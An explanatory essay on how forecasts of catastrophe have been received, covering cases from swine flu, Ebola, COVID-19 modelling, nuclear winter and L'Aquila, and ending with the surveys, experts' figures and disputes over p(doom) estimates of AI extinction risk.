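In October 2024, 44 climate scientists signed an open letter to the Nordic governments saying that policymakers had greatly underestimated the risk of a major change in the Atlantic's circulation. One of them, Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute, co-wrote a study the following year that ran climate models beyond 2100, where most had previously stopped. The deep northern circulation eventually shut down in 70% of the high-emission runs, 37% of the intermediate-emission runs and 25% of the low-emission runs. These percentages are not exactly probabilities,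 because the models have common flaws. That year, a team led by Jonathan Baker of Britain's Met Office found that winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going in all 34 models it examined, even under extreme conditions.

By the start of 2026, researchers still disagreed about the odds that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse, but the Icelandic government had already declared a possible collapse a national security risk. Rahmstorf had said that even a 10% chance would be far too high, an informal version of Weitzman's argument. He kept his post and his access to governments, and the Ditlevsens' critics challenged their method without questioning their motives.

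### Who lost a job

Hansen ran the Goddard Institute until he retired in 2013. In 2005 and 2006, NASA press officers tried to screen his lectures and interviews, and the agency's inspector general later found that the press office had played down climate science. But apart from the loss of the Energy Department's money, there is little clear evidence that any well-known climate scientist lost a grant or a post for describing a worst case. Lesser-known scientists may have lost more.

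The clearest dismissals were of two researchers who had taken action over climate change but had not published frightening numbers. In December 2022 the Earth scientist Rose Abramoff and the NASA researcher Peter Kalmus unrolled a banner at a large scientific conference, urging colleagues to leave the lab and take to the streets. The organisers expelled both, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory fired Abramoff the next month. In 2023 a German institute fired Gianluca Grimalda, who studied the social effects of climate change, after he refused to fly home from fieldwork in the Pacific.

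In 2025 President Trump used a dispute among scientists for political purposes. In a May executive order, he accused federal agencies of misleading the public with the highest emissions scenario, which Burgess and his co-authors had criticised as overused. The month before, his administration had dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers writing the next National Climate Assessment, including scientists who had been cautious in their public statements. It also ended the lease on the Goddard Institute's offices in New York, where Hansen had worked until 2013.

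## What happens when a forecast catastrophe does not come, or follows reassurance?

People learn the outcome of an epidemic or earthquake within months or days, while the worst cases for the climate concern 2100. Once they know the outcome, they judge the forecaster by it, which is often unfair to anyone who gave a low probability.

### What ten safe years prove

Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% per decade and forecaster B puts it at 0.1%. A listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. Then a decade passes safely, an outcome to which A had given a probability of 0.9 and B 0.999. Bayes' rule, which reweights each view by how strongly it predicted what happened, gives the listener's new trust in A:

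(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47

Trust in A should fall from 50% to 47%, which nobody would notice. If the catastrophe had come, trust in A would have jumped to 99%. More quiet decades lower it slowly:

| Safe years | Trust in A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 37% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 200 | 11% |

A decade without catastrophe does much more damage to a forecaster who claimed certainty, as C. P. Snow did about nuclear explosions. A long list of forecasts is also easier to test than a single one. If A gives 10% for each of twenty unrelated disasters, B gives 0.1% for each, and none happens, trust in A should drop from 50% to about 11%. Health agencies issue many warnings, so their records can be stronger evidence against them than one missed epidemic.

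### The pandemic that stayed at Fort Dix

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new strain of flu related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, the deadliest flu pandemic on record. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the new strain. On March 10 David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), met his outside advisers. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) found that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but none argued for a number aloud.

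As the estimate moved up the government, a chance of perhaps one in ten came to be stated as a certainty within five days. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" in his memo to the health secretary, David Mathews. When Mathews asked for the probability, a senior health official answered, "Unknown." Mathews then told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of having refused to give numbers.

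In 1976, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. The program had a budget of $137 million and reached 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). No pandemic came, but some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing illness. Their risk of developing it was about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the rate among the unvaccinated, and their risk of dying of it was 1 in 2 million. Officials stopped the campaign on December 16.

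Sencer lost his job the following February. According to *Califano Comes In*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's book, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, and his staff had decided that Sencer had run the agency too long and that swine flu had made him less effective. They promised him confidentiality, but the news leaked during a public meeting, and Califano took him aside against a wall in full view of reporters. The networks took this for a firing on the spot. Sencer later became New York City's health commissioner, but when he died in 2011, his obituary was headlined *Official known for '76 swine flu fiasco has died* (Stobbe, 2011).

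If Sencer had published the advisers' range, people would have had reason to expect no pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted numbers because experts whose estimates differ have to explain why. But a number might not have changed the decision. Mathews told them that no politician could face voters after a pandemic and say the chance had been "just two or five percent".

Sencer's clearer mistake was to treat making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, had asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead, and nobody answered him. Sencer's staff did not want to wait because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that. But vaccine kept in a stockpile could not have paralysed anyone. Sencer therefore suffered for a policy, its side effects and a change of government, although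 he had never stated a probability of catastrophe.

The damage to public trust is harder to measure. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting backlash against flu vaccination. Two years after the event, Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small but admitted that nobody had good information.

### Five million to 150 million

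On September 29, 2005, his first day as the UN's coordinator for avian and human flu, David Nabarro told reporters that he was not at liberty to predict how many people a pandemic would kill. He said the range "could be anything from 5 to 150 million", according to ABC News' *How Many People Could Bird Flu Kill?* The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed 66 people by then and did not spread easily between humans. Nabarro's range was very wide and conditional on a pandemic, but many reports gave only the upper end.

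The World Health Organization (WHO) disowned Nabarro's forecast of up to 150 million flu deaths the next day. Its spokesman, Dick Thompson, preferred an estimate of 2 to 7.4 million and said he didn't think Nabarro would "say the same sort of thing again" (Dawn's *WHO backs away from forecast of 150m flu deaths*). Thompson conceded that "All of this is guesswork". Fox News' *WHO allays bird flu fears, revising epidemic predictions* reports scientists' estimates ranging from under 2 million to 360 million, and a prediction of 100 million by a regional head of the WHO the year before. Nabarro's range therefore represented expert opinion better than Thompson's did.

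H5N1 didn't cause a pandemic in the following years, and the 2009 flu pandemic, caused by a different virus, killed fewer people than the WHO's lower figure. This didn't hold Nabarro back. He kept the flu post until 2014, led the UN's response to Ebola, and served as a WHO envoy on COVID-19. King Charles knighted him in 2023, according to the Associated Press' *David Nabarro, British physician who led UN response to Ebola and COVID-19*.

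### 1.4 million Ebola cases

In the summer of 2014, Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The CDC's leaders asked their best-known modeller, Martin Meltzer, how bad it could get if nobody did more. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues expected about 8,000 recorded cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the end of September, with cases doubling roughly every 20 days. At that pace there would be about 390,000 by January 20. The epidemic in Liberia was growing faster than average, which raised the total to 550,000. They thought officials were recording only two cases in five, so they multiplied by 2.5 and got 1.4 million. They added that their higher projections would become "very unlikely" once governments carried out the measures they had already promised.

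About 21,000 cases had been recorded by mid-January. Associated Press' *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy* calls the projection 65 times too high. That comparison is a little unfair, because the projected 1.4 million included unrecorded cases and the 21,000 did not. The projection of 550,000, which left out unrecorded cases, was still about 26 times too high.

Foreign aid accounts for only part of the gap. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) found that local outbreaks slowed after a few rounds of infection. This happened even in the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large-scale help arrived. Ebola spreads mostly among relatives, carers and mourners, and frightened people change how they nurse the sick and bury the dead. Meltzer and his colleagues had listed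 such changes among their study's limitations and suggested that projections of about three months might be more suitable than the nearly five months theirs covered.

Aaron King, a researcher at the University of Michigan, warned that people lose confidence in public health once "we cry wolf". Meltzer told the Associated Press, "I am not sorry." Keiji Fukuda, a former CDC colleague then at the WHO, thought the estimate had spurred countries to help, and Chowell and colleagues, who criticised the modelling, agreed that dire early forecasts had probably done so. But David Ozonoff of Boston University objected that calling an estimate motivational is another way of saying that it isn't scientific. He had a point, because if an agency chooses its figures to raise money, listeners have good reason to discount the next one, whether or not the money was well spent.

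### Imperial College's 510,000

On March 16, 2020, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and his team at Imperial College London published a set of scenarios for COVID-19. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others. In their simulation of homes, schools and workplaces, 81% of the population would then catch the virus if nobody did anything about it. They also assumed that it would kill 0.9% of those infected. For the roughly 65 million people in Great Britain, those figures alone give:

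65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000 deaths

The full simulation projected 510,000 Covid-19 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. These totals assumed no controls and no change in how people behaved, which Ferguson and colleagues called "unlikely". They estimated that isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding the elderly would halve the deaths. In some scenarios with lockdowns whenever the virus surged, they projected fewer than 20,000 deaths in Great Britain.

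Britain locked down on March 23. Two days later Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. TheBlaze claimed in the headline of *Scientist behind 'gold standard' model that predicted 500K deaths in UK* that he "admits he was off", but he had made no such admission. National Review, a conservative magazine that did not favour lockdowns, pointed out that he had moved from one scenario in his paper to another because the government had changed its policy. Thomas House, another modeller, complained in Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic* that the media describe every scenario as a prediction and then call the models terrible when it doesn't happen.

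Ferguson's low figure of 20,000 deaths, which critics had treated as an admission of exaggeration, was a serious underestimate. Britain passed it within about a month and had over 125,000 confirmed deaths after a year, according to the AIER, an American free-market institute that opposed lockdowns.

Some criticisms of the model were better:

- The 510,000 described a country in which people went on as usual while hospitals overflowed. Ferguson and colleagues knew this wouldn't happen, but a reader could easily take the whole difference between 510,000 and a lockdown scenario as lives that only a lockdown could save.
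- Sweden closed much less than its neighbours did. The Imperial team's projections for it, which The Daily Economy's *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew* dug out of a spreadsheet, were up to 90,157 deaths without any measures and 42,473 with social distancing. Sweden had just over 13,000 after a year. The 90,157 is the wrong comparison, since Swedes did keep their distance, but the 42,473 is a fair one and was about three times too high. The epidemic wasn't over after a year, though vaccines had begun to arrive.
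- The team had not released its code when governments began relying on the results. A software specialist later called it a "buggy mess" in The Daily Telegraph. Stephen Eglen of Cambridge reran it that June and reproduced the published findings, so the mess had not produced the 510,000. Outsiders should still have had the chance to check it in March.

COVID-19 eventually killed over 200,000 people in Britain and more than a million in the United States, despite lockdowns and vaccines. Those death tolls make the estimates for an uncontrolled epidemic look high but not absurd. Ferguson resigned from the government's scientific advisory group in May 2020, after newspapers revealed that a woman had visited him at home during the lockdown, but he kept his chair at Imperial.

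### Nuclear winter and the Kuwaiti oil fires

Nobody has been able to test the best-known forecast about the climate after a nuclear war. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a study in Science, known as TTAPS after their initials. They calculated that after a 5,000-megaton nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. They called this nuclear winter. Their estimate was conditional on such a war, and they did not give a probability of one happening. Sagan, an astronomer whom millions knew from television, had described the results two months earlier in Parade, a Sunday newspaper magazine, which annoyed colleagues who thought the paper should come first.

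The TTAPS team had modelled a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to supply heat. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, the climatologist who described the "double ethical bind", reported that a three-dimensional model produced much milder cooling. They wrote that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability". The TTAPS team revised its estimate in 1990 to an average summer cooling of 10 to 20 °C in the northern mid-latitudes, which would still ruin harvests. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that the cold could last for a decade. Researchers still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere.

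In January 1991, as war began over Kuwait, Sagan applied similar reasoning to the country's oil wells. He warned on television that if Iraq set them on fire, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia, and he compared the possible effect to the "year without a summer" that followed the 1815 eruption of Tambora. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist on the same programme, expected the smoke to stay low and wash out within days. Iraqi troops burned more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf at noon and lowered temperatures there by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and it did not damage Asian harvests. Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

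Sceptics have cited the Kuwait oil fires against nuclear winter ever since. The fires are some evidence against it, because Sagan's forecast for Kuwait also relied on sunlight heating dark smoke and lifting it. But they tested this mechanism only weakly, because oil wells burning in a desert for months produce far less smoke at any one time than hundreds of cities burning at once.

The effect of the Kuwait forecast on Sagan's standing is uncertain. In 1992, a year after the Kuwait oil fires, members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him. The recorded objections were mainly that he was a populariser whose research did not merit election. In 1994 the Academy gave him its highest honour for public service. Colleagues had resented his fame long before he wrote about nuclear war, and Harvard had denied him tenure in 1968.

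### "No danger" at L'Aquila

By March 2009, small tremors had been shaking the Italian town of L'Aquila for months. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, and the authorities reported him to the police for spreading alarm. Shortly before the government's Major Risks Commission met in the town on March 31, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, told a television interviewer that, according to the scientific community, "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* reports that most seismologists consider this wrong. Scientists at the meeting said that a major earthquake was possible but did not call it certain. Six days later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

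The prosecutor charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter, arguing that 29 of the dead would have left their homes if officials had not reassured them. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. They were never charged with failing to predict the earthquake, although many headlines claimed that Italy had jailed scientists for that. The judge, Marco Billi, blamed them for their "complete failure to properly analyse" the threat (Science Chronicle, 2016) and for ignoring a 1995 paper forecasting a major earthquake there by 2015. He also faulted their "conscious and uncritical" part in what he called a "media operation" by the head of Civil Protection (Physics World).

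On November 10, 2014, an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Eos reported that he might not have to serve it. Residents outside the court shouted "shame". Italy's supreme court upheld both decisions a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). De Bernardinis, the only defendant whose conviction stood, had told the public there was no danger in an interview he recorded before the scientists met.

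Nobody at L'Aquila gave the residents a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tremors had raised the chance of a major earthquake that week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An official could truthfully have said that a major earthquake was very unlikely but that the danger was a hundred times higher than usual. Someone living in an old stone house who heard both facts might have slept in the car.

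The CDC made a similar mistake the same autumn as its Ebola projection. On October 2, 2014, its director, Tom Frieden, said that "essentially any hospital in the country can safely take care of Ebola." Ten days later, officials confirmed that a nurse in Dallas had caught it from a patient, and they soon confirmed a second nurse's infection. Carome (2014), in *CDC Director's False Assurances on Ebola*, called this a textbook lesson in squandering credibility. Within two months, the agency had been far too pessimistic about Ebola in West Africa and too confident about it in Texas. Frieden kept his post until the administration changed in 2017.

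### Which mistake costs more

The worst personal consequences have followed false reassurance rather than false alarms. De Bernardinis got a criminal conviction, and six scientists spent two years under prison sentences before their acquittal, while Sencer lost one job and found another. But prosecutors investigate a reassurance only after a disaster, and most reassurances are not followed by one. If 1,000 swarms of tremors each have a 1% chance of leading to a major earthquake, then in about 990 cases an official who says "no danger" will look right and one who sounds the alarm will look foolish. NASA's managers also looked right about the shuttle for 24 flights before Challenger.

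Frequent false alarms can still be good policy. Ignoring side effects, and assuming that it would work, a $137 million vaccination programme is worth buying at a 2% chance of a pandemic if it would prevent more than $6.85 billion in damage:

$137 million / 0.02 = $6.85 billion

A government that followed this rule would be right to pay for a programme each time, but 49 out of 50 programmes would end without a pandemic, and somebody would probably call each of those a fiasco. Sencer's staff saw this problem in advance. One recalled expecting to be blamed for wasting money if the flu didn't come and for giving too few injections if it did, and called it "a no-win situation".

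A warning that prevents a disaster can damage the reputation of whoever gave it. Suppose A says that a disaster is 90% likely unless people act, and B says 1%. People act, which cuts the probability of disaster by 95%, whichever forecast was right. A's estimate is now 4.5% and B's is 0.05%. If no disaster happens, a listener who initially thought A and B equally likely to be right should still give A about a 49% chance of having been right. The absence of a disaster is almost no evidence against A, but most people will think it shows that A was wrong.

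To claim credit for averting a catastrophe, a forecaster has to show what would have happened otherwise, which usually means returning to the disputed model. Imperial College's researchers estimated that lockdowns and other measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries by early May 2020, but they compared actual deaths with their own model of an epidemic without those measures. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) used the CDC's model in the same way. That model had projected 23,000 Liberian cases by the end of October 2014, and officials recorded 6,525. Washington and Meltzer credited treatment units alone with preventing 2,244 cases, a small part of the gap, and safer care in the community with preventing more. Places where help came late or governments did less, such as that first Guinean district and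 Sweden, offer a more independent check. In both, the disaster was smaller than the modellers had projected, partly because people had protected themselves without waiting for orders.

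## How were AI extinction estimates received before September 2026?

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University surveyed participants at its conference on global catastrophes about how likely various disasters were before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The median estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction was 5%, the same as for weapons built by molecular nanotechnology and higher than for war or pandemics. The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19%.

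The participants seem to have thought of AI differently from the other dangers. Their median estimates gave nuclear war a 10% chance of killing a billion people and a 1% chance of killing everyone. For AI both medians were 5%, as if any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. Most participants specialized in risks other than AI, such as asteroids or bioweapons. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

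For years, estimates of AI extinction risk circulated mainly among people who already took the subject seriously. The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have coined "p(doom)" in 2009, in a comment on the web forum LessWrong. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, answered a question for the same forum about the chance that badly made AI would cause extinction within a year of reaching roughly human level. He said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reprints the exchange. The answer does not seem to have hurt Legg, and Google bought his company three years later.

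### Four versions of one question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began polling authors from leading AI conferences in 2016. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the median respondent in the first survey gave 5% to an outcome described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". The much larger 2023 survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put several versions of the question to 2,778 researchers:

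| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that outperform people at every task have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

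The most commonly quoted figures, a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, come from the version with a 100-year limit. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if nine people answer 5% and one answers 99%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.4%.

The bottom row gives reason to doubt that these estimates are reliable measurements. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be likelier than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave higher answers than those asked the general question, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance in who got which question. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed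 by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked.

In January 2024 the press reported a survey estimate of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines left out that this estimate also covered human disempowerment, and that about 55% of respondents said concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

### What the famous figures refer to

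On May 30, 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 80% could both sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, put his own estimate above 80% later that year.

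Interviewers wanted numbers anyway.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Bengio, 2023 | About 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | Not given |
| Yann LeCun, 2024 | Under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | Not given |
| Dario Amodei, July 2023 | 10% or 20% | "this will go wrong" | Not given |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given |
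| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of building powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly ruined its future | Within 10 years of building powerful AI |

Hinton gave his figure to BBC radio, and NDTV noted that it was up from 10%. Six months earlier, he had said that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to between 10% and 20% to account for other experts' views. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives only the figure above 50%.

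Bengio based his 20% estimate on several guesses, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that such AI would then turn against humanity or that people would use it to do so. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, said that extinction by AI was less likely than by asteroid.

The estimates from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are the hardest to interpret. He gave the earlier one in an interview with Fortune (2023). Two years later, when an interviewer asked him on stage for his p(doom), he answered "I really hate that term" and then gave the 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He also said there was a 75% chance that things would go "really, really well". Those add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre outcome, so he was probably expressing a mood rather than assigning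 a probability to each possible outcome. Lists of p(doom) figures nevertheless include his 25% alongside Hinton's estimate of extinction. The figure from Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, more than doubles when he includes bad futures that most people survive, which shows how much an estimate depends on the outcome chosen.

### Do the numbers rest on anything?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made most fully the objection that a probability needs past cases or a known mechanism. Asteroid researchers can count small impacts and use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases or known mechanism to work from, and Narayanan and Kapoor called their probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

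Their main evidence came from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which participants spent months trying to change one another's minds about extinction by 2100, though few changed their estimates much. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions.

A good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain why by comparing two hypothetical forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event. The other also knows it but never forecasts below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasters agree 99% of the time and otherwise differ by less than one percentage point. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably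 which one was better.

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities let the public see who has been right about AI progress, and that they complement other methods such as scenario planning. This is a good defence of forecasts about next year's AI models, which Narayanan and Kapoor also accept, but it does little to justify a forecast of extinction.

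A reader who commented under the original essay challenged Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on AI development were "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they could know whether a policy would raise or lower it. They also said that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable political principle, but nuclear regulators start from the opposite one and require a reactor's builder to show that it is safe. The poor quality of the extinction estimates isn't a reason for a government to choose one principle over the other.

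Lohn (2026), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* to keep the numbers but report ignorance separately. An expert would divide 100% among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and not knowing. One expert might have 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance. Another might have 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. If each has to give a single probability based on the evidence they do have, both say 25%:

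0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25

A minister who hears "25%" from both experts would not know that the second expert's estimate conveys almost no information. Lohn's scheme would make it harder for critics to accuse that expert of false precision, but it would also make the estimate less interesting as news.

Some of the people most pessimistic about AI also dislike p(doom). On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call a single figure defeatist, because it doesn't distinguish a person who thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe from one who thinks it could but won't. They also complain that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "a bit like baseball cards".

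### Who answers, and who pays for the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything.

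The results partly test that complaint. Only the question in the table's top row included the assumption, and its mean answer, 9%, was the lowest of the four. The other three questions asked directly about extinction. Respondents to the top-row question also had to divide 100% among several good and bad outcomes, which probably lowered their answers. So the wording did affect the results, but this assumption doesn't seem to have inflated them.

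Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. A funder's interest is a reason to examine a survey's design more closely. This one's biggest weakness was that only 15% of the researchers who received an invitation took part.

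Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower one, that would still be 6% to 8% of everyone invited. The critics can therefore argue that the typical researcher is less worried than the survey implies, but not that only a handful of eccentrics are worried.

Self-selection can produce extreme results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion of AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a similar question before the event began. At the low end, Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that Metaculus users put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI responsible for about three of the five percentage points.

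Some of the disagreement may come from how much people have read about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the field's basic ideas. Grace and colleagues found higher estimates among researchers who had thought more about the risks. Learning about the risks may make people more worried, but people who find a danger alarming are also more likely to read about it.

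### Why 3% of researchers can worry most about a 5% risk

A team led from University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, the main coder of the answers, reported the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% that mentioned hype. Malicious use was the most common concern at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

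This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey. Suppose 100 researchers each think there is a 5% chance of extinction by AI and a 95% chance that criminals will use it for fraud. If a pollster asks what worries them most, all 100 may say fraud and none extinction, but if asked for the probability of extinction, their median answer is 5%. The open question measures what comes to mind first, while the probability question measures a belief that respondents may hardly ever think about and may have made up on the spot.

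The AI Impacts respondents responded similarly when asked about eleven possible problems over the next thirty years. They expressed concern most often about the spread of false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The UCL coders counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, the three categories account for at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into several. That is still a small minority, but "3%" somewhat understates how many researchers worry most about losing control of AI.

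In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so most of them would agree with a researcher who says "5%" in public. Few would support a researcher who talks about extinction all the time, so dismissive colleagues may be objecting to the emphasis rather than the number.

Another complaint about emphasis is that extinction talk crowds out present harms. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took the survey and regretted it, told Scientific American that vague notions of extinction served as "a smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Grace answered that different concerns "all add together" as reasons for care. Van Erven's argument holds only if public attention is limited, so that attention to extinction reduces attention to problems such as discrimination or privacy. That is plausible for a newspaper's front page or a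 parliamentary timetable, but less obviously true of individual readers, on whom experimenters have tested it directly.

### The charge that fear is a business strategy

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit an industry or company, for example by making them so burdensome that only the largest firms can comply. Sacks was replying to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee (2025), *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder.

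Sacks's quarrel with Anthropic was about policy, and Amodei's 25% estimate, given only four weeks earlier, doesn't seem to have provoked it. Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Anthropic had in fact opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and backed SB 53, a Californian law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures.

Amodei (2025) replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company.

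The exemption is good evidence against the specific accusation, because a law that covers Anthropic and its biggest rivals but leaves out startups is a poor way to crush startups. It doesn't rule out the general suspicion, because a company can profit from looking responsible, and a startup that grows past $500 million has to comply.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. On the same podcast, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and so making business harder for the whole industry. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Amodei denied executives' warnings were the main cause of the public's mistrust. Amodei thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

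Baker's complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings are advertising, because it would be odd for a marketing campaign to make customers hostile and provoke the White House. Fear could still help to get laws passed, or convince investors that the product is powerful, while putting off everybody else. But the UCL team found that researchers in industry and universities were about equally concerned about extinction, which would be surprising if the industry were inventing the worry to sell its products.

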